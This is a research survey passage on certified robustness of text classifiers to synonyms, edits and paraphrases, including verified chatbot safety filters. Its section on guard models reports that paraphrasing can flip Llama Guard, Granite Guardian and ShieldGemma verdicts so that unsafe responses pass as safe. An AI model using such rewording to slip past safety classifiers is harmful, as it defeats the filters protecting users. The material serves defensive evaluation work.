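Before drawing a box, Casadio and colleagues rotate the space so that its axes follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose three sentences had the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest upright box around them has an area of 4 and includes the corner (0, 2), which is far from all three. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to a line segment through the three points. Real vectors do not line up this neatly, but the rotation still removes empty space, and a smaller box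 is easier to verify.

Casadio and colleagues tested the method on two sets of queries where a missed case could have legal or medical consequences. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 queries. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether the system is human, and another 680 are ambiguous. They put both groups in one class, because an unnecessary disclosure does little harm, which gave 3,400 boxes. The medical set has 2,917 queries from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. The classifier has to recognise these so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The boxes for this set surround 989 medical queries.

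The comparison method uses no example rewordings. It draws a cube around each sentence, containing every vector within a fixed distance ε of it in each coordinate. The table shows how many regions ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and Marabou, a complete one, could prove, and how many newly generated sentences fell inside at least one region.

| Queries | Region | Verifier | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, best robust training | New sentences inside |
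|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | ERAN | 88.67% | 98.22% | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | Marabou | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot | boxes, word edits | Marabou | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | ERAN | 97.86% | 99.60% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | Marabou | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical | boxes, Polyjuice | Marabou | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

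Almost all of the smallest cubes can be proved, but they are almost useless because they contain so few new sentences, only 10 of 11,209 for the medical queries. A single box around all the positive sentences of a dataset, trimmed to exclude the negative ones, contains 50.91% of the new R-U-A-Robot sentences and 37.13% of the medical ones, but ERAN could not verify the box for either dataset.

Between these extremes, the boxes have different advantages over the larger cubes on the two sets. On R-U-A-Robot, the average box has about the same volume as the cube (1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ compared with 10⁻³⁰), but the boxes contain more of the new sentences and are far easier to prove. On the medical queries, the Polyjuice boxes are about 200 times as large as the cubes and contain only 28 more sentences, but a larger share of the boxes is proved.

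The robust training in the table is adversarial training on vectors instead of sentences, with a search for the worst vector in each box. It lowers accuracy on ordinary queries by about one percentage point. Adding the Polyjuice sentences to the training data is not a substitute, because it lowered the share of medical boxes that Marabou could prove from 61.57% to 38.22%.

For the best medical network, αβ-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes and Marabou proved 82.24%. Two complete verifiers should agree whenever both finish, so Marabou probably ran out of time on some boxes. The choice of verifier matters more among incomplete ones, and ERAN proved 57.36% of the same boxes.

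The 47.67% figure is the study's highest for regions that the verifiers could prove in appreciable numbers. Casadio and colleagues consider it encouraging because the boxes fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the space that the training sentences span. The figure needs several qualifications as a measure of protection against paraphrases.

- The new R-U-A-Robot sentences contain typos and word edits, such as a deleted word or a changed tense. None of them comes from a paraphrase generator.
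- A sentence counts if it falls in any of the 3,400 boxes, proved or not. At most 45.12% of these boxes were provable. If each sentence lay in one box and the sentences were spread evenly, about 22% would lie in a proved box. The true share could be higher, because boxes may overlap, or lower, because small boxes are easier to prove and hold fewer sentences.
- Some of the new sentences may repeat those that defined the boxes. Changing a verb's tense, for example, often has only one possible result.

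The medical figure combines sentences from Polyjuice with typos and word edits, so it does not give the share of paraphrases either.

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna and trained on boxes around all three kinds of variant. On altered R-U-A-Robot test queries, the classifier's recall on identity questions rose from 71.86% to 94.66%, while its precision fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, precision fell from 95.49% to 58.46%. The boxes for the larger encoders were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume, and the networks on top of those encoders were harder to verify.

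The method has since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark called safeNLP. Its regions are 30-dimensional boxes around Sentence-BERT vectors of text altered by typos, word edits and Vicuna rephrasings.

### The embedding gap

The weak point of these proofs is the embedding gap, the mismatch described in the first section between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. No procedure turns an arbitrary vector back into text, so a verifier can prove a property of a region without anyone knowing which sentences the region contains. Casadio and colleagues also use the term for cases where the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

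A box can therefore be nearly empty, as the smallest cubes are. Boxes around examples can also leave out genuine rewordings. Suppose six random rewordings of a query define its box. In any one coordinate, a seventh is equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven, so it lies between the lowest and highest of the others with probability 5/7. To fall inside the box, it must do so in all 30 coordinates. If these varied independently, the probability would be (5/7)³⁰, or about 1 in 24,000, and it would take about 87 rewordings to raise it to one half. The measured shares are much higher, partly because real coordinates are not independent and a sentence that misses its own box can land in a neighbouring one. Still, a box around a handful of paraphrases covers a small part of the region that further paraphrases would occupy.

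Conversely, a box can contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence does not ask whether the system is human. If its vector lies in a proved box, the classifier will provably misclassify it as an identity question. They propose reporting an "embedding error" with every such proof, which is the share of boxes that contain at least one known sentence from another class.

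Koomullil's measurements suggest that the problem is worse for short texts. Koomullil compared how far a text's vector moves under paraphrases and under edits that change the meaning. For short questions designed to be difficult, the edits that changed the meaning moved the vector further than paraphrases did in only 20–30% of cases, compared with 98–100% for long paragraphs. A box wide enough to hold a short question's paraphrases is therefore likely to contain edits that change its meaning too. The queries in both of Casadio and colleagues' data sets are mostly short.

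Encoders also disagree about how close a paraphrase is to the original. Casadio and colleagues found that 67% to 82% of Vicuna's R-U-A-Robot rephrasings stayed within a fixed angle of the original, depending on the encoder. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that exploit this disagreement. A paraphrase can stay close to the original in one encoder but move far enough in the classifier's own encoder to change the label. A proof over a box in the classifier's space remains valid, but such a paraphrase may lie outside the box.

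This gap makes a failed proof hard to interpret. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around the internal vectors of 10,000 known toxic texts, without paraphrases, for classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last step, a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the lowest score in a box lies at one corner and the check is exact. In every configuration, that corner scored below the threshold for toxic text. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they state that nobody can recover a prompt from such a vector. The corner may belong to no prompt, like the corner in the "good film" example that combined the numbers of two different words. The result therefore proves that the classifiers are not constant over these boxes, but not that any toxic text gets past them.

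## Which rewordings each set reaches

A substitution set leaves out many ordinary rewordings. The table shows whether each of ten rewordings of "I highly recommend it" is in a substitution set whose generous synonym lists include "strongly" for "highly" and "endorse" for "recommend". The last two columns give the number of positions where the words differ and the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements (word edits) that produces the rewording. Both counts ignore punctuation.

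| Rewording | Change | In the substitution set | Words that differ in place | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I strongly recommend it | one synonym | yes | 1 | 1 |
| I strongly endorse it | two synonyms | yes | 2 | 2 |
| I recommend it | word dropped | no | different length | 1 |
| I very highly recommend it | word added | no | different length | 1 |
| I recommend it highly | new order | no | 3 | 2 |
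| It is highly recommended | active to passive | no | 4 | 4 |
| I can't recommend it highly enough | idiom | no | different length | 3 |
| I recommend it in the strongest terms | phrase for a word | no | different length | 5 |
| My advice is simple. See it | split into two sentences | no | different length | 5 |
| Do yourself a favour and see this film | full rewording | no | different length | 8 |

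Longer synonym lists would not add the other eight, because a substitution set allows only one word in place of each word and keeps the order. The passive version also has four words, but it would be in the set only if "it" were listed as a synonym of "I" and "is" as a synonym of "highly". Merged sentences are usually outside the set for the same reasons as split ones. A few reorderings are in the set. For example, "an enjoyable, good film" is in the set for "a good, enjoyable film" if each adjective is on the other's list and "an" is on the list for "a".

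Substitution sets leave gaps even within the fixed structure, since almost half of Jia and colleagues' vocabulary has no synonyms. Huang and colleagues leave paraphrases and back-translation out of their specification, and they also exclude attacks that try to make a model's output longer. According to *CERT-ED*, inserting a single word voids a substitution certificate.

### Any word at a few positions

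Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do not use synonym lists, because a defender rarely knows the attacker's list. TextFooler, for example, chooses among 50 neighbours for each word, while BERT-Attack has a language model propose replacements during the attack. The paper's method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a text, blanks out a random share of the words in each, classifies the copies and takes a vote. Its perturbation set contains every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most d words, whatever the new words are, so it includes misspellings.

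The proof uses the same counting argument as *CluCERT*. News items in the AG News collection average about 38 words, so blanking out 90% of an item that long leaves four words in each copy. If an attacker changes five words, a copy contains none of them with probability C(33, 4)/C(38, 4) = 0.55, so at most 45% of the votes can change. The winning label would therefore need about 94.6% of the votes on the original text to be sure of keeping more than half.

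Zeng and colleagues lower this requirement to about 90.2%. They multiply the 45% by a factor β, the share of copies with the winning label among those that keep an altered position. They approximate β by the overall vote share instead of computing it for the worst choice of positions. An attacker who picks the positions that matter most can make the true β higher, so the certificate is weaker than its stated 95% confidence suggests. With six altered words, the probability that a copy keeps none of them falls from 0.55 to 0.49, and no vote share is large enough with or without β.

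The certified radius of a text is the largest number of changes for which its certificate holds. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of five words on AG News, about 11% of a text, and an accuracy of 91.1% when they blank 90% of the words. When they blank only 40%, accuracy rises to 96.2% but the median radius falls to one word.

On film-review sentences from SST, the median never exceeds two words. A median of two requires blanking at least 70% of each sentence, which lowers accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. When 90% is blanked, accuracy is 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the few words that carry the sentiment are usually missing.

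### Reordering, insertion and deletion

*Text-CRS* has a separate certificate for each of four operations, and each one measures distance differently.

- **Synonyms:** the sum of the ranks of the chosen synonyms. For a 50-word text, a radius of 200 allows every word to become any of its four closest synonyms.
- **Reordering:** the sum of the distances that words move. The radius is λ times the lead of the winning label, where λ is the size of the groups within which the method shuffles words.
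- **Insertion:** the movement of words, as for reordering, together with a limit on how far the inserted vectors are from those they displace.
- **Deletion:** the movement of words, together with the number of words removed.

With BERT and the lowest noise setting, 89.6% to 92.2% of a sample of 500 film reviews have a correct label and a certificate, depending on the operation. An undefended BERT labels 91.5% correctly. The certified figures appear to count any certified text, however small its radius.

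The radii are hard to translate into ordinary edits. Suppose a classifier's input has room for four words. Deleting "I" from "I highly recommend it" moves each of the other three words one place and the leftover blank three places to the end, for a total of six. But λ is at most the input length, four, so no vote can certify this deletion. Deleting "it" instead moves nothing, because the blank is already at the end.

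An appendix to *CERT-ED* generalises the calculation to show that the deletion and insertion certificates of *Text-CRS* cannot guarantee robustness to one arbitrary edit on any input longer than two words. This is the worst case, where the text fills the whole input, and a short text followed by blanks has more room.

*CERT-ED* itself covers all three kinds of edit at once, as does *AdaptDel*. Each word disappears from a copy with probability p, and the remaining words close up, so an inserted word does not push the others out of place. Suppose two texts are r edits apart. When chance deletes all the edited words, the copies of the two texts are the same, which happens with probability pʳ. This takes the place of the overlap O in SAFER, so the lead has to reach 2(1 − pʳ), and the certified radius is

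r = log(1 − lead/2) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9, a lead of 0.6 gives a radius of three, and even a unanimous vote gives only six. A higher p allows a larger radius but leaves the classifier fewer words. At p = 0.9, it receives about 23 words of a 231-word film review.

The table compares random deletion with RanMASK on five datasets, with RoBERTa as the underlying classifier. The last two datasets are for detecting unreliable news. RanMASK's radius counts words changed in place, while *CERT-ED*'s counts edits of any kind.

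| Texts | Average words | Accuracy, no defence | RanMASK: accuracy | RanMASK: median radius | *CERT-ED*: accuracy | *CERT-ED*: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.91% | 2 | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 86.87% | 2 | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam messages | 228 | 98.02% | 97.65% | 6 | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 97.91% | 6 | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 90.10% | 7 | 92.07% | 8 |

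For spam messages, the median radius rises to ten edits at p = 0.95, and accuracy is still 97.81%. Ten edits are enough to replace a sentence like "I highly recommend it" with "Do yourself a favour and see this film" anywhere in the message. No substitution certificate covers that kind of change.

The method cannot certify the four-word review on its own against eight edits. That would require a deletion rate p of at least 0.917, which leaves 71% of the copies of a four-word review empty. The classifier gives all empty copies the same label, so the vote would give every four-word review that label.

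The number of texts in a set is a poor guide to which rewordings it includes. Two edits to a film review can produce about 10¹⁴ texts, but nearly all of them are strings that nobody would write, such as "I banana recommend it".

### The inserted "not"

For "I highly recommend it", a set that allows any one inserted word contains both "I very highly recommend it" and "I highly recommend avoiding it". For "The film is good", it contains "The film is not good". As with "I hardly recommend it", certifying the correct label for "The film is good" means misclassifying "The film is not good". Each of these two sentences is in the other's set, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a certified radius of zero on both.

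The same reasoning limits every edit-distance certificate. If the nearest text with a different correct label is k edits away, a classifier that labels both texts correctly can have a radius of at most k − 1. Adding one "not" seldom reverses the verdict of a 231-word review, so a radius of two is compatible with good accuracy on reviews of that length. In a one-line review, one "not" often does reverse the verdict, and a classifier that labels both versions correctly then has a radius of zero.

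The results in the table fit this explanation. Film reviews and spam messages have almost the same average length, but the median radius is two for film reviews and six for spam. *CERT-ED* attributes such differences to the task, since sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while signs of fake news tend to be spread across a text. Accuracy on unaltered text also falls most for film reviews, by 5.2 points, and the paper suggests that the presence or absence of "not" may be a cause.

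A narrower set could permit only listed insertions, such as "very" and "really". This would exclude "not" and "avoiding", just as a synonym list can exclude "hardly". The restriction would not improve the voting bounds of RanMASK and *CERT-ED*, because those bounds hold for any new word.

### Classifiers outside their certified sets

A classifier can correctly label a text that its certificate does not cover. *Text-CRS* reports a test of SAFER, whose certificate covers only synonyms, on altered texts that had fooled an undefended classifier. Averaged over the data sets and models tested, SAFER correctly labelled 80.0% of the reordered texts, 71.8% and 75.7% of the texts from two insertion attacks, and 66.8% of the texts with words deleted. Its certified accuracy on TextFooler's synonym swaps was 86.5%. SAFER therefore gave some protection outside its synonym set, but that protection was weaker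 and not guaranteed.

RanMASK has no certificate for insertions, yet it resisted the insertion attack BAE-I better than *CERT-ED* did. Under this attack, accuracy on film reviews was 81.9% for RanMASK, 71.1% for *CERT-ED* and 28.1% for undefended RoBERTa. Part of the gap may come from the ten-minute limit on each attack, because RanMASK takes about three times as long to classify a text, which leaves time for fewer attempts.

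None of these tests used whole-sentence paraphrases. *Text-CRS* and *CERT-ED* both describe such attacks but tested only changes to words or characters, as did Zeng and colleagues. The reason given in *Text-CRS* is that rewriting a whole sentence makes it hard to preserve the meaning. The results therefore don't show how a classifier with a synonym certificate would treat "Do yourself a favour and see this film".

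### What a generator's list reaches

A paraphrase generator could write all ten rewordings in the first table, but a sampled list covers only the exact sentences on it. Casadio and colleagues' 47.67% figure for boxes does not measure how many paraphrases a generator reaches, because they counted sentences with typos and word edits.

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often a list contains a rewording that changes a guard model's verdict. Their texts came from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B wrote the rewordings, then filtered them by judging each one yes or no, with instructions to be strict and to watch for negations.

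The filter reaches the paper's reported precision of over 90% only at a very strict setting. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the basic setting, 64% of the pairs it accepted were good matches, and it found 57% of all the good matches. When they kept only the answers to which Qwen gave a probability of at least 98%, precision rose to 92%, but the filter accepted only 24 pairs and found 6.5% of the good matches.

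The 64% precision probably understates the quality of the paraphrase lists, because only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were good matches. If four in five of Qwen's rewordings were good before filtering, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. But if the benchmark is a guide, the filter discards about four in ten good paraphrases at best, which limits the set's reach.

Pinneri and Louizos gave the original responses and their paraphrases to six open guard models, which score a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The flip rate is the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that scores on the other side of 0.5, which changes the verdict. They report this rate separately for responses originally scored at most 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and at least 0.75. The last column uses paraphrases in four other styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate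 talk.

| Guard model | Flips, originally unsafe | Flips, in between | Flips, originally safe | Flips, originally safe, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 6.47% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 13.26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 18.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 49.44% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 9.69% |
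| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 11.52% |

The large percentages for unsafe responses are the worrying ones, because they mean that rewording can make an unsafe response pass as safe. They may rest on few examples, since several of them equal simple fractions such as 3/4, 3/5 and 5/14. The rates also depend on how many paraphrases each list contains. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, a list of 20 independent ones would contain at least one that changed it 64% of the time.

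The last column shows how much a list can miss. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen has to preserve tone as well as meaning, which discourages changes of style. Fewer than 1% of the safe responses flip on those lists, compared with 6% to 49% for the four other styles. Some of the increase comes from rewrites that altered the meaning, such as one that turned a remark about women avoiding computer science into advice to avoid it. Even so, a guard model that passes every test on the ordinary list can fail on rewordings that the same generator writes under a different prompt.

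The two sets written by people also contain rewordings that score very differently from the original. In one set, made up of ways to decline a request, Llama Guard 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976 over many prompts, but for at least one prompt the sentence's score differed from the original refusal's by 0.988.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give the same score to every paraphrase in a list. Using the average score as the target produced few flips, but largely by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy on a benchmark with human labels fell. They preferred a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so that these outliers do not pull it up. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile, and otherwise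 it is about the 40th.

With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Benchmark accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five models and barely changed for the sixth. On the four other styles, flips among unsafe responses fell for all six models, but flips among safe responses rose for three (from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite Guardian 8B). Consistency on one list of paraphrases thus carried over only partly to rewordings outside it. Pinneri and Louizos did not measure what share of people's own rewordings their lists contain. They propose human-written variants from other domains as a stronger test for future work.

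## Which set admits edits that change the meaning

Synonym lists and paraphrase generators both produce some texts that no longer mean what the original meant. Most measurements for synonyms come from studies of attack programs, which take replacements from the same dictionaries and word vectors as certified sets. These programs stop as soon as an altered text fools a classifier, so their output is not a random sample of the set. The evidence on paraphrase generators is mostly single examples and tests of the filters meant to remove bad output.

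### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that the attack program PWWS had altered until a BERT classifier got the topic wrong. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, and it had replaced 26,600 words, about six per item. Chiang and Lee used software to guess each replaced word's sense in the original sentence, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense.

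- 20.2% of the replacements were matched-sense synonyms.
- 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, as "urge" is for "recommend" in a film review.
- About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

Software that guesses word senses makes mistakes, so some of the 75.4% may be correct synonyms. Using a synonym for the wrong sense also doesn't always change the label. "I highly advocate it" is odd English but still a positive review, and a news item with six odd words is usually still recognisable as sport or business.

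In a second test, Chiang and Lee examined whole candidate lists instead of the words an attack had chosen. For words that TextFooler had changed in the same news collection, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and sorted them with WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
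|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Over nine in ten candidates fall in the last column, "everything else". Chiang and Lee consider them mostly unrelated words, based on reading examples, but no human raters judged the column. WordNet is also a strict standard. Counter-fitting pulls together pairs from the Paraphrase Database, which are looser than WordNet's groups, so an acceptable near-synonym can land in that column. Conversely, a WordNet synonym in the right sense may not fit the neighbouring words.

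Certified sets use shorter lists. Jia and colleagues take at most eight neighbours, and the nearest ones are probably better than the twentieth or thirtieth. But even if all the WordNet synonyms counted in the table were among the first eight of the 30 neighbours, a full list of eight would contain 1.23 synonyms on average (15%), and only 0.22 (3% of the list) would have the right sense. The distance limit and the language-model filter remove further candidates, so the share in the final sets could be higher.

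### What the filters miss

Attack programs and certified sets use automatic filters to remove bad candidates. The most common filter sets a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee measured how well such a threshold separates matched-sense synonyms from each type of bad candidate, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Matched-sense synonyms against | Score |
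|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The threshold removes opposites and unrelated words but keeps most words that are synonyms only in another sense. Raising it doesn't help much, because other forms of the same word tend to be closer than true synonyms, so a stricter limit favours "recommends" over "commend". This matters for SAFER, whose synonym sets depend on a cosine threshold alone.

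The antonym score is less impressive than it looks because Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, and Mrkšić and colleagues had already used WordNet's antonyms to push vectors apart. The test therefore mostly covers pairs that counter-fitting was trained to separate. It shows little about reversals that no dictionary lists as opposites, which may include "hardly" for "highly".

Another common filter uses a sentence encoder to turn the original and altered passages into vectors, and rejects the swap if their cosine similarity is too low, typically below about 0.85. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item with candidates of a single type and measured the similarity in a window of seven words on either side of a swap. The average stayed above roughly 0.80 even with random common words, and it fell at almost the same rate with antonyms as with synonyms. Similarities were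 higher still when they compared the full text. Chiang and Lee suggest that most encoders have not learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Grammar checkers also miss many errors, although grammatical errors usually change the meaning less. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the checker LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text, about 22% of the number introduced.

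### How people label the altered texts

Chiang and Lee's counts do not measure how readers judge the altered texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The texts were reviews of films and services, at most 50 words long. Nine attack programs produced the altered versions by changing reviews until a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave the wrong sentiment. Each person first labelled five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, without seeing two versions of the same text. Each then compared four altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 (no) to 4 (yes) whether the meaning had stayed the same.

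People chose the official label for 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. The paper describes the other 28.14% of altered texts as ones that people would put in a different class, but people also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points.

That drop can mean two things. Suppose people misread altered texts as often as unaltered ones, and the swaps reversed the sentiment of a share c of the texts. Then

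c = (0.8878 − 0.7186) / (0.8878 − 0.1122) ≈ 22%.

If the swaps instead made some texts so confusing that people guessed, about 44% of the texts would have been confusing (0.1692 / (0.8878 − 0.5)). Both explanations are probably partly right. Average clarity on a four-point scale fell from 3.44 for unaltered texts to 2.60 for altered ones, so confusion played some part.

The results differ greatly between programs, and the source of the replacement words accounts for much of the pattern.

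| Attack program | Source of replacements | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet, a hand-built lexical database | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
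| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |

With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to guessing. The two programs missing from the table, IGA and one named after Kuleshov, scored 87.5% and 86.8%. Along with FGA and TextFooler, they were the only programs with no statistically significant difference between how accurately people labelled the altered and unaltered texts.

Judged against WordNet, as Chiang and Lee did, counter-fitted neighbour lists contain barely one synonym in 30. Yet readers labelled texts built from those lists more accurately than texts built from WordNet, so the WordNet count is a poor predictor of which lists preserve the label. Antonyms offer a better explanation. Chiang and Lee found none among the counter-fitted neighbours, but found one in roughly every 11 to 17 of BERT's lists. An attack program looks for the candidate that most harms the classifier's prediction,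 so it is likely to choose an antonym when one is available.

Fluent edits can still change the meaning. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared several attack programs on sentences from film reviews and scored the fluency of the results with a language model. BAE's altered sentences had an average perplexity of 287, compared with 431 for TextFooler's (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Yet in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, which used different texts, people labelled BAE's texts correctly far less often than TextFooler's. This is because a language model that scores word sequences can accept "I hardly recommend it", which is fluent. The language-model filter in the sets of Jia and colleagues (2019) has the same limitation and depends on counter-fitting to keep opposites off the list.

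### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

The most favourable human ratings come from Alzantot and colleagues' study, which introduced the neighbour rule. In that study, 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment of the altered reviews, which is higher than the 88.78% for unaltered texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. The two studies used different texts and readers, though, and Alzantot and colleagues report no figure for unaltered reviews to compare with the 92.3%.

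The same volunteers compared 100 altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues call a small difference, although it is only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) tested the same attack program more directly. Raters saw both versions of each text and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Alzantot attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4 for an acceptable attack. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the survey had only ten participants, so the exact averages are uncertain.

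These results are compatible, because keeping the sentiment is much easier than keeping the meaning. One of Alzantot and colleagues' altered reviews changes "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters". A reader may well object that "horrific" changes the meaning, but would still see that the review is negative.

Later papers sometimes blur the distinction between changing a sentence's meaning and changing its sentiment. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56.5% of Hou and colleagues' attacks "change the semantics of the sentence", and cites the difficulty of preserving meaning as the reason for studying changes to single characters instead. Hou and colleagues do not appear to have measured meaning. Four annotators labelled the sentiment of 100 altered film-review sentences. On average, 43.5% of their labels matched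 the original, and the 56.5% is apparently the share that did not.

The 56.5% figure is hard to interpret as a rate of meaning change. Annotators also disagree with the official labels on some unaltered sentences, which would make the figure too high. But an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment, which would make the figure too low.

Agreement of 43.5% still counts against the method. Confusing sentences alone would lead to about 50% agreement, so the lower figure suggests that many sentences switched to the opposite label. This happened even though Hou and colleagues allowed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to change and used WordNet to remove antonyms from the candidates. The replacements came from a masked language model, not a synonym list, so the result is weak evidence about the sets that Jia and colleagues or Ye and colleagues certified. BAE did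 slightly worse in the same test, with 39.75%.

### From attacks to certified sets

The human ratings cover only texts that fooled a classifier, and this selection can make edits that change the meaning look more or less common than they are in the whole set. If one text in a set of 10,000 has a different correct label from the original, a perfect classifier changes its answer only for that text. An attack program that searches the whole set then finds only that text, so all of its successes change the correct label, although only 0.01% of the set does.

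An ordinary classifier, by contrast, can fail on a harmless swap such as "youngsters" for "kids". The attack then stops, and nobody sees the worse members of the set. The better the classifier, the larger the share of successful attacks that change the true label. The rates in the studies above are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the share of bad texts in a set. If a certified set contains even one label-changing text, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in the set, and an attack that aims only to fool a classifier is not designed to find such texts.

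Dyrmishi and colleagues come closest to auditing a certified set in their test of FGA, an attack from the 2019 paper in which Jia and colleagues also introduced their certificates. People labelled 84.2% of FGA's texts correctly, 4.6 points fewer than for unaltered texts. If FGA's texts received an even share of the answers, about 210, the difference is significant at the 5% level but narrowly misses the study's 1% level. By the same calculation as before, it corresponds to about 6% of the texts being reversed or 12% being confusing. So most of the errors this attack provokes are real classifier errors, and a certificate that rules them out is useful.

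However, FGA, like the Alzantot attack, could change at most 20% of the words, while the certificate has no such limit. It is uncertain how bad texts become beyond 20%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and the share of correct labels in texts with up to 40% of their words changed, but readers rated the meaning as less clear and less well preserved when more words had changed.

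One bad entry in each substitution list is enough to put a wrong word in nearly every member of the set. Suppose a review has 33 replaceable words, each with nine options, exactly one of which is wrong for the context. A random member of the set then contains 33/9 ≈ 3.7 wrong words on average, and only (8/9)³³, or about 2%, of the members contain none. Four wrong words will often leave a long review's label unchanged, but the set also contains the text in which all 33 words are wrong.

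### Paraphrases that lose the point

Paraphrase generators can rewrite a whole query into one with a different meaning, an error no synonym list can make. In Casadio and colleagues' embedding-gap example, Vicuna turned a query ending in "are you one?" into small talk.

Most of Vicuna's individual choices are defensible, such as "take pleasure in" for "like" and "having a conversation" for "chat". But Vicuna also changed the statement about the speaker into a question to the listener and dropped the three-word question at the end, and that short question was why the text belonged to the class of questions about being human. Synonym substitution cannot remove a whole clause or easily turn a statement into a question.

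Casadio and colleagues recommend checking generated variants with human evaluation, cosine similarity and ROUGE-N, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. The two automatic measures have trouble detecting these errors. The small-talk version shares almost no words with the original, but neither does a good full paraphrase, so both get low ROUGE-N scores. A high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved either, because "I hardly recommend it" shares three of its four words with the original review.

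Researchers still use similarity thresholds to filter paraphrases. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text partly on paraphrases from flan-t5-base, a small language model, keeping only those whose sentence vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the original's. In preliminary experiments, lower thresholds admitted paraphrases that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety.

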